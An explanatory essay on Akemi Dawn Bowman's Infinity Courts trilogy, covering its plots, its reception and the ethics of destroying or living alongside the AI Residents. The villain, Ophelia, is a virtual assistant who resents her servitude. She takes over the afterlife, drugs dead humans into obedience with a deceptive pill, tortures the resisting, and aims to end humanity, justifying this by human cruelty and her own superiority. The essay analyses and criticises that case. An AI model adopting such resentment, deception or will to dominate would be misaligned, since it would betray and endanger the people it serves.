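# Akemi Dawn Bowman's The Infinity Courts and its AI queen, Ophelia

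## What are the Infinity Courts novels, and what happens in them?

*The Infinity Courts* (2021), *The Genesis Wars* (2022) and *The Afterlands* (2026) form a trilogy of young adult novels by Akemi Dawn Bowman, an American-born writer who lives in Scotland. The heroine, Nami Miyamoto, dies at eighteen and wakes in Infinity, an afterlife made from human consciousness. Its queen is Ophelia, who was the most popular virtual assistant on Earth, similar to Siri or Alexa. She has taken over Infinity and makes dead humans serve her as she served people on Earth. The novels follow the war between Ophelia's forces and the few humans who are still free, and Nami's doubts about how her side plans to win.

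Bowman wrote realistic fiction before *The Infinity Courts*. Her first novel, *Starfish* (2017), was a finalist for the William C. Morris Award, an American prize for debut authors of books for teenagers. She followed it with *Summer Bird Blue* (2018) and *Harley in the Sky* (2020). In *THE INFINITY COURTS is finally here*, published the day the new book came out, Bowman (2021) called it her fourth published novel, her first science fiction or fantasy and her first series. In a note to readers on Goodreads' *The Infinity Courts* page, she described it as "a mash-up of superpowers, robots, and Jane Austen". The description fits, since humans in Infinity can develop unusual abilities by learning to control their own consciousness, the villains are machines, and much of the first book takes place in a court with princes and balls. At least one Goodreads reader who had expected science fiction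 felt as if she were in a period drama.

Readers first heard of the series as a duology. Utopia State of Mind's blog review, *The Infinity Courts by Akemi Dawn Bowman*, recalls the excitement of hearing about a science fiction duology, and The Nerd Daily's *Q&A* with Bowman still uses the word "duology" in its introduction. On 25 February 2021, just under six weeks before the first volume was published, Bowman (2021) announced on her website that there would be three books. Some readers missed the news and reached the last page of the second book in spring 2022 expecting the story to end there.

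Simon & Schuster published *The Infinity Courts* on 6 April 2021 and *The Genesis Wars* on 19 April 2022. *The Afterlands* did not appear in the United States until 14 April 2026, almost four years later. The publisher's British site lists its release date as 12 November 2026.

### The Infinity Courts

At the start of *The Infinity Courts*, Nami has just finished high school with good grades, gets on with her parents and younger sister Mei, and is becoming more than friends with her best friend, Finn. She also talks to Ophelia, the assistant on her O-Tech watch. School Library Journal's review mentions that Nami treats Ophelia like a real person, seeing no reason not to be nice if the assistant helps her through her teens. On her way to a party, Nami walks into an armed robbery at a gas station's convenience store, and the robber shoots and kills her.

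Nami wakes in Infinity, where new arrivals are offered a pill to take their pain away. According to one reader review on Goodreads, the pill is a trick, and anyone who swallows it loses their consciousness and becomes a servant. Nami refuses it, and a small band of free humans rescues her before Ophelia's side can subdue her by other means. She therefore remains one of the few "aware" humans in Infinity, the novels' term for those with a conscious mind and a will of their own.

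Her rescuers, the Colony, are enemies of the Residents ("Rezzies" for short, in Publishers Weekly's review of *The Infinity Courts* (2021)), the AI beings Ophelia created to hold Infinity and rule its humans. The Residents live in four territories, the Courts of Victory, Famine, War and Death, each under a Resident prince. The first book does not explain why there are four Courts, or why an afterlife needs both a War and a Famine. Culturess (2021), in *The Infinity Courts has an intriguing premise but sadly underdeveloped characters*, complained that Bowman never explains the Courts' themes or the balance between them.

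The Colony's members come from different countries and centuries. Nami gets to know Annika, Theo, Shura, Ahmet and Gil, who all support the war but for different reasons. BookPage's review of *The Infinity Courts* (2021) highlights Theo, who feels for the humans under Ophelia's control, and Ahmet, who wants to keep as much of his own humanity as he can. The group's leader fights so that her lover, who gave herself up to save her, will not have done so in vain. Gil is curt with Nami and slow to trust her, largely because she keeps seeing good in the enemy.

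After the rescue, the Colony expects Nami to help it destroy every Resident. She cannot bear the thought of her family one day arriving in the Infinity she has seen, but she is also unwilling to take part in mass killing, so she looks for a way for humans and Residents to share the place. Her decision is harder because she remembers trusting the Ophelia on her wrist and begins to form a bond with the queen. She and the Colony argue over whether to destroy the Residents throughout all three books.

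Most of the first volume takes place in the court of Victory and involves more spying and disguise than battle. Several reviewers found it slow. Berry, in *Parents' Guide to The Infinity Courts*, for the review site Common Sense Media, thought the plot sags in the middle and picks up speed near the end, and Publishers Weekly had a similar complaint. During the slow stretch, Nami and Gil grow close. Then Nami learns that Ophelia is close to finding a way to get rid of humans for good, and she comes across a captive who she believes is still aware. She decides to act, but the plan fails.

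In the wreckage, Nami discovers that the Gil she knows is an impostor, a twist that nearly every reader of the book mentions and few give away. According to a review of the sequel on Goodreads' *The Genesis Wars* page, Prince Caelan, one of the four princes and a son of Ophelia, had been posing as him. Nami had confided in Caelan and was falling in love with him, while he, the Resident ruler of Victory, sat in on the Colony's plans to wipe out his own kind.

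The deception may explain why one reader lists a love triangle among the book's familiar pleasures while another says there isn't one. It also supports both sides of the larger argument about Residents. Nami had argued that a Resident might be worth knowing, and she had come to know one very well without realising it. But that Resident had lied to her from the day they met, which fits the Colony's argument that no Resident deserves trust.

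The Residents capture Nami's friends. She escapes alone, and the book ends as she follows the stars out of the Courts towards safety. Some readers loved the abrupt ending, but one felt as if somebody had torn out the last few pages.

### The Genesis Wars

The second novel begins ten months later. (One reader pointed out that Bowman counts time in months despite repeatedly saying that there is no time in Infinity.) Nami has reached the Borderlands, a region beyond the Four Courts where clans of free humans live in relative peace, and she spends her days training for a rescue. In the opening scene, she is in a snowy forest with a sea-glass dagger, and someone is hunting her. A few readers found this disorienting because the fight involves people the first book never introduced.

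Nami has changed too. She used to worry about hurting anybody, but now she wants revenge on Caelan and blames herself for the loss of her friends. She tries to persuade the clans to march on the Courts with her, but they refuse because they know how strong Ophelia is and prefer to stay out of her reach. YA Books Central's *explosive and intriguing YA fantasy sequel* review found this stretch slow and described roughly the first half of the book as filler.

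In the meantime, Nami learns to enter other people's minds without their permission, according to a summary by LibraryAware, a book information service for libraries. The answers she needs are in Caelan's mind, and after his betrayal she is not sure that she can face him again. This power is now her best weapon, but it is an awkward one, because her case against Ophelia is that humans in Infinity lose control of their own minds. Bowman seems aware of this, as mind control appears in the content warnings for the second book but not the first.

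When someone among the clans frames her for a crime, Nami sets off without them, accompanied by Nix, a very large blue leopard. She travels to the court of War, whose prince, Ettore, is Caelan's brother and enjoys torture. The tone becomes darker here. People are dismembered and burned in the fighting, and because the dead cannot easily die again, their suffering can last a long time. Kirkus Reviews judged that *The Genesis Wars* has more action than the first book but lacks its more complex reflections on being human.

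In War, Nami is taken in by Genesis, the community of free humans that gives the book its title. They are not quite the allies she hoped for, as their leader's plans do not seem to include the welfare of every human in Infinity. Kirkus remarks that Nami can no longer count on any alliance, with Residents or with other humans.

She meets friends from the Colony again, and Caelan too. At first she refuses to believe anything he tells her, but then she starts to wonder whether she misunderstood his betrayal, and by the end she trusts him again. Readers disagreed about this. Bookstacked, a site for young adult books, saw the pair as the afterlife's best hope, because if one human and one Resident can get along, perhaps the rest can too. Others thought she was remarkably quick to forgive a man who had manipulated her.

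The last chapters of *The Genesis Wars*, the second book, contain two large twists that the published reviews don't reveal. One is very probably the arrival in Infinity of Nami's sister, Mei, though no reviewer quite says so. Nami has dreaded Mei's eventual death and passage into Infinity from the beginning. According to the Kirkus review of the third book, *The Afterlands*, Mei is leading a human army in Infinity when that book opens. The same review says Nami has been out of the fight for a century, so Mei could have died and arrived during that time. But hints from readers of *The Genesis Wars* point to its final pages. One reader had spent the book waiting for a certain character, who appeared in the cliffhanger. Another, puzzling over the ending, noted that Mei was ten when Nami died and that nobody in Infinity can tell how many years have passed on Earth.

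### Where The Afterlands begins

At the start of the third novel, Nami returns to the war and finds that her side is winning. Victory and Famine lie in ruins. A man named Ozias, who used to lead the fight against the Residents, has overthrown the court of Death. He is presumably the Genesis leader whose motives looked doubtful. The surviving Residents have gathered in the Capital. The humans have split into factions with uneasy alliances, and they owe a good part of their success to Mei's army.

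Caelan is missing. On her website's page for the novel, *The Afterlands*, Bowman explains why without naming him, writing that the boy to whom Nami gave her heart "has been dragged back to the Capital to have his memory erased". Nami wants to persuade her sister to make peace and believes she needs Caelan to do it. YA Books Central's *The Afterlands (The Infinity Courts, #3)* (2026) adds that she pleads with Mei and the military, but hardly anyone is willing to listen. She sets out to look for her friends.

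In the first book, Nami asked a handful of desperate rebels to spare an enemy who had all the power. Now she has to ask the same of an army close to victory, commanded by the little sister she went to war for.

### Reception

The first novel has received most of the honours. Locus (2022), the science fiction magazine, lists it among the ten finalists for that year's award for best young adult novel, which went to Charlie Jane Anders's *Victories Greater Than Death*. (Bowman's biography says the whole series was a finalist, but the list names only *The Infinity Courts*.) School Library Journal called it "cerebral and pulse-pounding" in a starred review, which American trade journals give to books they especially recommend. BookPage also gave it a starred review, in April 2021, and thought its philosophical tone set it apart from other genre fiction for teenagers. Bowman's page for the book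 says it was on Locus's recommended reading list and has editions in Russia, Brazil, Turkey and Romania.

Other critics were less enthusiastic. Publishers Weekly found the worldbuilding vague, though it liked the revelations in the final third. Culturess enjoyed the setting and wanted more of it, but thought the characters were two-dimensional and Nami's scruples so repetitive that they began to sound like whining. Many Goodreads readers, including some who admire the questions she raises, also feel that Bowman repeats the same moral problem every other chapter in nearly the same words.

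*The Genesis Wars* was received less warmly. School Library Journal praised Nami's growth into her powers but concluded that the book "ultimately suffers from middle book syndrome". Critics liked the finale, *The Afterlands*, better. Kirkus called it a satisfying conclusion but said Bowman leaves the fates of some secondary villains underexplored to spend more time on Ophelia. YA Books Central gave the book five out of five.

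Goodreads users rated the second book higher than the first, although professional reviewers had mostly preferred the first. Before the last volume was published, the site's *Akemi Dawn Bowman* page showed an average of 3.66 out of 5 for *The Infinity Courts*, from 3,753 ratings, and 3.98 for *The Genesis Wars*, from 742. The first book's average was the lowest of the ten works listed there; *Starfish* had 4.18. The most likely explanation for the second book's higher score is that people who disliked the first book did not continue. The second has about a fifth as many ratings, probably from readers who had enjoyed the first. *The Afterlands* averaged 4.55, but only twenty people had rated it, all before it went on sale.

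## How does a virtual assistant become queen of the afterlife?

Nami first knows Ophelia as the assistant on her O-Tech watch. According to Bookstacked's *‘The Infinity Courts’ by Akemi Dawn Bowman questions what makes us human*, she talks to Ophelia like a best friend and laughs at all her generic jokes. School Library Journal calls this a "weird habit". Most other people seem to treat Ophelia like a gadget, giving her orders without wondering what she thinks of them.

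Ophelia thinks badly of humans. According to Simon & Schuster's synopsis, they forced her to serve, and Publishers Weekly adds that she grew tired of it. Berry goes further, writing that she wants revenge on humanity, and Farr, in *Featured Review*, a piece on the second book for YA Books Central, describes a world that Ophelia made out of hatred. If she had only been tired of service, stopping would have been enough, but she used the afterlife, where all humans eventually arrive, to go after the people she had served.

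How Ophelia got there is less clear. In her interview with The Nerd Daily, Bowman mentions "artificial intelligence hacking into the afterlife" while imagining how strange Jane Austen would find the idea. The idea makes some sense because Infinity consists of human consciousness. Everyone in it has left a body behind, so a mind that never had one is at no obvious disadvantage. But no reviewer describes how Ophelia crossed over from the world's watches and phones, or whether anybody tried to stop her.

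The timing is also odd, because Ophelia is still the assistant on Nami's wrist when Nami dies, yet Nami wakes to find her already queen, ruling four courts and fighting a war. Either one copy of Ophelia kept taking orders on Earth while another ruled the dead, or a single mind did both at once, which would have given her new cause for resentment every day.

### A kingdom of copies

Once inside, Ophelia made the Residents to cement her power, according to Kirkus Reviews (2021). The Residents are AIs served by dead humans. Bowman treats them as AIs in the interview, where she contrasts the humans, individuals who share a goal, with AIs whom Ophelia created for a purpose. One Goodreads reader confuses the Residents with their servants, describing the Residents as dead humans who agreed to give up their free will and obey the queen.

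Bowman also has a rule that AIs in her world cannot make anything new, so everything Ophelia has built copies or adapts something from the human world. She has plenty of material, because she had access to Google and, as Bowman puts it, "literally knows everything about human history". This is presumably how she could still produce a whole population. The Residents are beautiful and look human, and they live under princes and hold balls. Some readers complained that a novel about a rogue AI felt like a period drama, but that is a consequence of the rule.

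Ophelia also took her plan for the Four Courts from a human story about the end of the world. Bowman loosely based the courts and their princes on the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse, the riders in the Bible's Book of Revelation who bring conquest, war, famine and death. She liked the idea of Ophelia ending humanity with four horsemen of her own, each with a part to play.

In a review on the site Bookclubs, the book blog Cyn's Workshop takes the rule further, explaining that AIs enslave human minds because they can only mimic. Bowman doesn't go that far in the interview, but the explanation suits Infinity, where much depends on human thought, including the powers that aware humans develop. Culturess mentions creatures called Nightlings and Daylings, which form out of fear and out of dreams. Ophelia has conquered a world that responds to imagination, though she has none herself. One of the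 most quoted lines in the book, "Infinity was never built for you; it was built for dreamers", sounds like something a human would tell a Resident.

### What happens to the dead

A newcomer sees none of this at first. Bookstacked describes a serene place full of blissfully happy people who are strangely insistent that Nami swallow the pill. An end to pain must tempt someone who has just died, perhaps violently, and newcomers don't know that they will lose their awareness in exchange.

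This part of Ophelia's rule most closely copies her own life. Kirkus remarks that she uses humans much as humans used her. Like a virtual assistant, the people who wait on the Residents take orders and ask for nothing in return. But humans built Ophelia to serve, and most of them probably didn't know she was someone they could ask. Ophelia knows her servants were people, because she has to remove their awareness before they will obey. She also relies on a lie to remove it, while nothing in the accounts of her life on Earth suggests that anyone had to trick her into serving.

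Those who stay aware face worse treatment. Kirkus's review of the second book describes Residents who hunt humans, and a Goodreads reader of the first says they torture the aware physically and emotionally. The court of War has a particularly bad reputation. Kirkus introduces Gil as the only human to survive it, but the Gil Nami knows turns out to be Prince Caelan in disguise, which makes the story of his survival harder to trust.

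Ophelia's own treatment doesn't easily explain the torture. People ordered her about and took little interest in her, but no reviewer mentions anybody hurting her for pleasure, as Prince Ettore hurts people in War. If Ophelia can only copy, as Bowman's rule has it, she could have learned torture from human history. According to Cyn's Workshop, Nami thinks the Residents learned their bad qualities from humans. On that reading, Ophelia copied the use of servants from how humans treated her, and the torture from how they have treated one another.

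Ophelia's final aim doesn't mirror anything humans did to her. In Simon & Schuster's synopsis, she is close to finding a way to eradicate human existence. School Library Journal instead describes her goal as enslaving all of humanity the way humans enslaved her. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, since a queen who wants servants has a reason to keep them. The publisher's version has better support, because Bowman herself speaks of Ophelia "ending humanity". Servitude may be a step toward that end. The dead in Infinity cannot easily die again, so until Ophelia finds a way to destroy them, emptying their minds may be the closest she can get.

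Destroying the humans would create a problem for Ophelia. If the Residents depend on human minds for whatever they can't create, they would be left with only old material to copy, in an afterlife made from the consciousness of the people they had destroyed. No reviewer explains how she expects to manage after that.

Bowman's page for the third book, *The Afterlands*, mentions the erasure of the Resident prince Caelan's memory, which is very like what the pill does. The regime apparently deals with inconvenient minds in much the same way, whether they are human or Resident.

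Caelan's divided loyalties also complicate the way Bowman first presents the AIs. Bowman told The Nerd Daily that human motivations were probably harder to write overall, but that Ophelia was the most difficult single character because she is essentially the "voice of the AIs" when readers meet her. Ophelia has to state the whole case for her side, while the humans are introduced as individuals who can disagree from the start.

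### Ophelia's case and the answer to it

Ophelia's case has two main parts, according to Goodreads readers. She condemns how humans treat each other, a judgement that one reader in 2021 found painfully true of current events. She also claims a right to rule humans because they are less advanced than she is, and says more than once that they do not deserve to exist. The reader who described this second argument works in AI, recognised it as the reasoning of colonialism, and was annoyed with Nami for seeking common ground with anyone who used it.

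Ophelia has a point about human cruelty, which Nami can hardly deny after being shot dead by a stranger robbing a convenience store. That cruelty might justify restraining cruel people, but Ophelia uses the pill to take the will of everybody she can reach, including the victims of cruelty.

The argument from superiority is weaker still, because it undermines her own complaint. If a more advanced being may rule a less advanced one, then humans did nothing very wrong in using an assistant they took for a simple program. Ophelia could reply that they were mistaken and that she was the more advanced one, but then her complaint would only be that the wrong party was in charge. To condemn what happened to her, she needs to believe that nobody should force a thinking being to serve, which she can't consistently believe while keeping servants of her own.

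None of this makes her resentment unreasonable. Goodreads' *The Infinity Courts Quotes*, a page of lines chosen by readers, includes a question about whether someone can be "wrong in how they behave but right in how they feel". The page doesn't identify the speaker or the person being discussed, but the phrase describes Ophelia rather well.

The same page has a quotation that is probably a reply to Ophelia or someone defending her rule: "All you've done is take away their free will. Their ability to be better." The speaker is again unnamed, but the position is Nami's. The speaker goes on to say that humans grow, change and learn from their mistakes.

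Under this reply, Ophelia can be right that humans have behaved badly and still be wrong to treat their past behaviour as a final verdict, because people who can choose may choose better next time. A servant who has swallowed the pill will never rob a shop, but will also never regret a past robbery or decide to live differently. By taking away their ability to choose, Ophelia has made sure that these servants can't prove her low opinion of humans wrong.

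One weakness of this answer is that humans had free will the whole time they were being cruel, and the chance that they would improve did not help anyone they hurt in the meantime. Most of them never learned to treat Ophelia better while she served them, and she could fairly ask how much longer she should have waited. Another line on the quotations page partly answers this objection. It suggests that people might become kinder if society put more effort into rehabilitation and less into throwing stones, though this is still a hope about what people could do.

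Bowman seems to side with the reply. She told The Nerd Daily that people learn best by making mistakes, and that she hopes the book will encourage readers to use their own voices even if they get things wrong. She also said she wanted to ask what one must give up for freedom, and whether freedom is even possible, in a story where both humans and AIs live in cages of some kind. If Residents can also learn from their mistakes, the argument from free will protects them too, which is a problem for the Colony.

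### How much the books explain

Culturess's reviewer wanted to know more about Ophelia's history and how the Courts came to exist, and was puzzled by a Labyrinth that appears to cycle through still more worlds. Publishers Weekly thought the vagueness weakened the first book. On Goodreads, one reader finished almost 500 pages feeling she knew nothing about the afterlife except that it had four courts and attractive AIs in charge. Another wondered why there were so few old people, when most people die old. A third, who loved the book, advised newcomers to get through the first hundred pages without thinking too hard about the science.

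Bowman's remarks about the Horsemen partly answer one of these complaints. Culturess asked why the system needs both a War and a Famine. Ophelia borrowed the four Horsemen as a ready-made set, so they don't have to form a sensible system of government. This is a good answer, but Bowman gave it in an interview, and the novel hadn't made it clear to a reviewer who read the whole book fairly carefully.

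The gap in Ophelia's history matters more. Readers can accept a Labyrinth without knowing what it is for, but they have to judge a queen whose whole justification is what happened to her before the story began. Accounts of the first book describe a cheerful assistant on a watch and then a tyrant, with little about how one became the other. In Bowman's defence, Nami narrates, and she only ever knew Ophelia from the outside. Nami was kinder to Ophelia than almost anyone else was, and still had no idea what she was going through. That ignorance makes Nami a believable witness, and it is part of what Ophelia resents.

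The second book expands the setting more than it explains the past. Farr thought its world-building expanded on the first book's and enjoyed seeing other courts, but she doesn't mention any new explanation of how Ophelia came to power. The third book may look further back, since the summary on Bowman's page mentions "the shadows of the past", though without specifying whose. Utopia State of Mind's *The Afterlands by Akemi Dawn Bowman* focuses on the cycle of revenge between the two sides and whether peace is possible without erasing one of them, and doesn't discuss Ophelia's past. Three of the four Courts have fallen by the time the third book opens, so the question of why Ophelia wanted four is much less urgent.

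## Should the humans destroy the AIs or live with them?

### The Colony's argument

The Colony wants to remove every Resident from Infinity for good. Its members have seen Residents enslave and torture the dead, some for centuries, and they know the Residents want to be rid of humans altogether. They also have to think of the living, because everyone on Earth will eventually arrive in Infinity, and the longer the war lasts, the more people the Residents can take.

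Self-defence justifies much of this. People may use force against someone who is enslaving them, and may kill if nothing less will stop the enslavement. But the Colony's plan covers every Resident, including any who have never harmed a human. To justify that, the Colony needs a further claim about what Residents are.

One possible claim is that the AIs have no minds. A program that only behaves like a person would have no moral status (its interests would not count for their own sake), and deleting it would be more like removing malware than killing. Berry suggests that families discuss whether mass murder is ever justified, even when the victim is "only a computer program". A Goodreads reader called trishla, who works in AI, calls Ophelia a virus that is no more alive than a chair.

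Alternatively, Residents may have minds but be unable to change. Ophelia made them to keep control of Infinity, so a Resident who stopped ruling humans would give up its purpose. If none of them can do that, any Resident the humans spare will remain a threat.

Either claim would support the Colony's plan, but its members should feel very differently about it depending on which is true. They have nothing to regret if Residents have no minds, but if Residents have minds that cannot change, the Colony intends to kill thinking beings for being what Ophelia made them, which is terrible even if it is necessary.

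### Nami's argument

Nami also wants to free the humans. Another Goodreads reader, Lucie V., explains that Nami objects only to killing every Resident to do it. The coexistence Nami hopes for would therefore have to end human servitude, and Ophelia could not go on ruling as she does now.

Nami's main reason is that she believes Residents have minds. Publishers Weekly reports that she can't condone the mass murder of any sentient life form, "artificial or otherwise". Sentient means able to feel, and if Residents can feel, it matters little that Ophelia built them. Nami also hopes that some of them could change if humans gave them the chance. She wants to judge each Resident individually instead of judging them as a group, as the Colony does.

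Nami's third argument is about ignorance. In a passage that a Goodreads reviewer copied out, she observes that the Colony wants the Residents gone just as the Residents want humans gone. She doubts that "destroying something we don't understand is how we prove we deserve to survive". She can make this argument without knowing whether Residents have minds, because if the humans kill them all and later learn that they had minds, nobody can undo the mistake.

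The Colony has answers to this. People suffer while the Colony waits, and anyone in a torture chamber in War might reasonably feel that understanding the Residents could come later. Nami's comparison between the two sides also leaves out that Ophelia attacked first. Ophelia raised the question of whether humans deserve to survive when she decided that they didn't. The Colony could fairly refuse to answer it, since people don't normally have to earn the right not to be exterminated.

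It is hard to tell from their behaviour whether Residents have minds. One Goodreads reader noticed how much art they keep around them, and thought they might wish they could create as well as humans do. That would be a sad wish, and a sign that they have minds. But another reader, who admired the Residents as characters, pointed out that they mimic being human and wondered whether an AI can want anything. Under Bowman's rule that AIs can only copy, a Resident with no inner life might behave just like one that felt this longing.

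### Caelan, Ozias and the evidence of the story

The plot offers better evidence, mainly through Prince Caelan. Kirkus Reviews (2021) ended its review of the first book by looking forward to a sequel that would explore whether Nami "has once again fallen prey to mistaken assumptions". She had been wrong about Caelan, who posed as Gil for most of the book. But the Colony had been wrong about him too. Its members hated Residents and had far more experience of them than Nami did, yet they let one attend their meetings.

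In the second book, Caelan becomes an ally, or at least someone Nami trusts again. Utopia State of Mind's *The Genesis Wars by Akemi Dawn Bowman* finds in that book the lesson that people can surprise us if we allow for the possibility of change. If Caelan has really changed, the claim that no Resident can change is false. Ophelia's side seems to believe he has, since they drag him back to the Capital to erase his memory, which would have little point if he could only ever do what his maker wanted.

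Prince Caelan's reform doesn't show that many other Residents are like him. He had spent months among humans and fallen in love with one, an experience few Residents can have had, and his brother Ettore shows no sign of improving. It would also be hard to tell who has changed, since a Resident who can pass for a human rebel can presumably pass for a repentant Resident. Nami's power to enter other minds might help, but she would have to search the thoughts of beings whose freedom she says she respects.

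The humans' behaviour also complicates the Colony's argument. In the second book, Nami can't fully trust the clans or the leader of Genesis. The longer of the two reviews on YA Books Central's *The Genesis Wars (The Infinity Courts, #2)* page notes that human imperfections have carried over into the afterlife. Nami can argue that Residents, like humans, shouldn't all be condemned for the bad behaviour of some. The Colony could reply that treacherous humans act for themselves, whereas the Residents, except for Caelan, run a system of slavery together.

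The strongest evidence for the Colony's position is that force works. By the start of *The Afterlands*, Ozias has overthrown the court of Death and two other Courts are in ruins. Nami's attempts to understand the Residents had achieved nothing comparable. Yet these victories weaken the case for killing every Resident. When the Residents held all of Infinity, the rebels could say they had no other way to stop them. Now that the surviving Residents have retreated to the Capital, the humans may be strong enough to contain them or bargain with them, unless Ophelia can still carry out her plan to eradicate humanity.

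### "Moral righteousness" and the colonialism objection

Bowman told The Nerd Daily that the book was always about "lifting a magnifying glass to this idea of 'moral righteousness'". She wanted to ask who gets to decide what is right and wrong, and whether people can disagree about fundamental things and still respect each other. These questions apply to Nami as well as Ophelia. Nami has barely arrived in Infinity when she starts telling people who have fought there for generations that they are going about it the wrong way. "You are no more chosen than we are," a line from the rebel Annika, would be a good answer to her.

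On Goodreads, trishla answers the question about respect with a firm no, at least when the disagreement is about whether one side should exist. Ophelia thinks humans should not exist, and trishla sees colonialist reasoning in her claim to rule them. The Colony has taken Nami in and protected her, yet she asks its members to be more considerate of their oppressors' feelings. She does not change her mind even after seeing the memories of tortured humans. In trishla's view, this talk of peace is "dangerous" because it puts the burden of reconciliation on the victims while the other side is still hurting them.

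Much of this is right. Nobody can share a world with Ophelia while she is trying to rid it of humans, and Nami makes her appeals when the Residents have offered nothing in return. Other people also suffer for Nami's principles. Several readers were angry that she would endanger the whole group to save one stranger, and when her attempt to act fails, the people taken prisoner are mostly her friends.

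But the comparison with colonialism doesn't lead to the Colony's conclusion. A colonised people has the right to throw out its rulers, but not to kill everyone in the rulers' nation. The objection therefore supports removing Ophelia from power, which Nami also wants. It is also hard to reconcile with trishla's remark about the chair, because an object without a mind can't colonise anyone. If Ophelia really believes that humans are inferior, then she has a mind of some kind, and it matters what the humans do to her. A reader could avoid this difficulty by saying that she only produces a coloniser's words without believing them, but then she would still be dangerous without being an oppressor to hate.

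How readers respond to Nami's sympathy may depend on their own lives. The StoryGraph reader elwirax wrote that empathy with oppressors reads differently to people who were abused alongside their families than to people whose families abused them. Someone whose family was abused by outsiders may see Nami's appeals as disloyal, while someone hurt by a parent may know what it is like to care about a person who is hurting them.

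Other readers value Nami because she refuses to destroy the AIs. One Goodreads reviewer complained that some fantasy novels glorify genocide, and loved how Bowman dealt with the ethics of wiping out an entire race. School Library Journal's reviewer found the book thought-provoking because it follows the war through a pacifist who tries to understand the enemy. Lucie V. admired Nami for continuing to hope when everyone told her she was wrong, but found her naive for ignoring people who knew Infinity much better.

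Another admirer on Goodreads compared the book to *Princess Mononoke*, Hayao Miyazaki's animated film in which the hero tries to make peace between two sides that have both suffered and caused suffering. The comparison fits Ophelia, who served humans for years, better than it fits the Residents. She created them after reaching Infinity, so no human ever made them serve, and any resentment they have about life on Earth came from her.

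Nami's side could draw on a fairly modest idea of peace. One line on Goodreads' quotations page begins, "Peace doesn't mean all the bad disappears", and defines peace as finding a way to live with the bad and get through the day. That would be easier to ask of the Colony, because its members would not have to like or forgive the Residents, only stop killing those who no longer threaten anyone.

### How well the novels argue it

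The Culturess reviewer didn't think the first book gave the Colony's case a good advocate. She complained that whenever a rebel begins to seem like a complicated person, there is another lecture on the need to kill all the Residents as soon as possible. She suspected that Bowman was keeping the characters distant so that readers would keep guessing about whom to trust. If so, the twist about Gil weakened the debate, because readers can't fully weigh the rebels' position when they hardly know the people who hold it.

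BookPage disagreed, finding that each rebel had private reasons for fighting and that the novel offered a range of answers to its moral questions instead of settling on one. Both descriptions could be accurate, since characters with different motives can still make the same speech. Nami's narration makes the rebels sound more alike, because readers only hear them when she is there to argue with them.

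Nami keeps returning to the same thoughts. On Goodreads, a reader called Elizabeth claimed that Nami has only four: the gruff boy, being a big sister, whether AIs deserve to live, and what to wear. The humans might also have considered what to do with a Resident who surrendered, or whether they could imprison the dangerous ones, but no reviewer mentions anyone raising either idea.

Elizabeth also thought nothing was at stake, because the characters are already dead. This seems unfair, since they can still lose their awareness or suffer for a very long time, and Ophelia is looking for a way to end them completely.

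In the second book, Nami, the main advocate for coexistence, is too hurt by Caelan's betrayal to feel much sympathy for Residents, and for a while she stops arguing for it. This helps explain why Kirkus Reviews found the sequel less reflective. School Library Journal felt that it revisited old material despite all its action. Some readers liked the change; one on Goodreads was grateful that Nami had become less self-righteous. Another thought the sequel took a side on whether an AI can have a soul, but through emotion rather than argument. The reader doesn't say which side, but it is probably that an AI can, since Nami ends the book trusting Caelan.

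### What The Afterlands settles

By the third book, most humans have adopted the Colony's old position. According to YA Books Central, they have decided that all Residents are evil, and a second wave of fighters is gaining ground and destroying the Residents. The reviewer observes that this black-and-white thinking allows the humans to do what they feel they must.

Nami still wonders whether humans and Residents can live together. In the publisher's description on Simon & Schuster's site for teenage readers, she sets off one last time to prove that "a bridge between humans and Residents really is possible". According to the description, she also blames her own mistakes for the state of Infinity, so she is no longer the newcomer who was sure she knew better than everyone else.

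Humans used Ophelia, she enslaved them, and now they are destroying the Residents she made. Utopia State of Mind argues for ending this cycle of revenge with a peace that spares both sides, because people who always choose hatred can never become better. A supporter of the war could answer that total victory would also end the cycle, since no Residents would be left to take revenge. But the humans would be doing to the Residents what Ophelia had planned to do to humans, and people on Earth could still build another assistant.

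The published reviews don't reveal whether Nami finds a way for humans and AIs to live together, or what happens to Ophelia. YA Books Central calls the ending satisfying "though a bit bittersweet", which could describe a peace that involved losses or several other outcomes. Kirkus Reviews praises the book's in-depth treatment of Ophelia's "past (and future) with humans". That suggests her story continues after the humans reach the Capital, but she could still change, give up her throne or die.

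## Is Ophelia a warning about how people treat AI assistants?

Several reviewers introduce Ophelia by comparing her to a real AI assistant. BookPage tells readers to think of Siri or Alexa, only "much more vengeful", Culturess also compares her to Siri, and Bookstacked begins by asking what life would look like if Siri ruled all humans. The Nerd Daily's interviewer suggests that people who make fun of Siri or Alexa should reconsider, in case she is waiting for them after death, and tells Bowman that Ophelia is "definitely a cautionary tale for us to treat Siri/Alexa better".

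Bowman says "please" and "thank you" to any AI, and admits that she naturally thinks of them as human. But she doesn't believe she set out to write a cautionary tale, and was more interested in who gets to decide what is right. The novel could still be a warning, since a writer can produce one without planning to, and Bowman's habit of thanking her devices makes her well placed to imagine an AI that minds how people treat it.

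Other readers take a different warning from the trilogy. On its page for *The Genesis Wars*, Common Sense Media suggests that families discuss whether AIs could be a threat in the future. A family could answer yes without believing that rudeness to Alexa would contribute to the threat.

### Would politeness have helped?

The plot supports the advice about manners less than one might expect. Nami talks to Ophelia like a friend, but when she dies, Ophelia's side offers her the same pill as everyone else. Her kindness may matter later, when she begins to form a bond with the queen. The Colony's members come from different centuries, so many people in Infinity must have died before anyone built a virtual assistant. They can't have been rude to Ophelia, yet she punishes them for what later generations did.

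Ophelia's main complaint is that she had to serve at all, not that people were rude to her. A polite order is still an order if the assistant can't refuse it. If everybody on Earth had said "please" to her, her days would have been more pleasant, but she would still have spent them serving. Bookstacked gets closer to her complaint when it asks how humans are better than an AI "who wants only to be free", but "only" is too generous, because she also wants to be rid of humans.

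Outside the novels, the usual argument for courtesy to machines is about people. Writing in Fortune, Darrow (2016) passed on the view that abusing a computerised assistant says something about the abuser, can offend anyone who overhears it and may encourage a habit of flying off the handle. Darrow's advice was to "do unto Siri as you would have Siri do unto you". (Ophelia follows a vengeful version of this rule, doing unto humans as they did unto her.)

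*‘Please Alexa’, ‘Thank you Siri’*, an Associated Press story in the South China Morning Post, raises the worry that assistants teach children to be rude and demanding. It describes a father in a polite family who asked Alexa nicely several times to turn down the volume at dinner. When that didn't work, he shouted, "Alexa, zip it." Amazon and Google have both released features that encourage children to ask politely.

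One parent quoted in the magazine Nautilus objects to children thinking they have to say "please" to "a surveillance system". Nami's story partly supports this objection. She is slower than the rebels to see the queen as an enemy, partly because she remembers how much she trusted the Ophelia on her watch. A person can be polite to a device without trusting it, but Nami did both, and many children probably do too.

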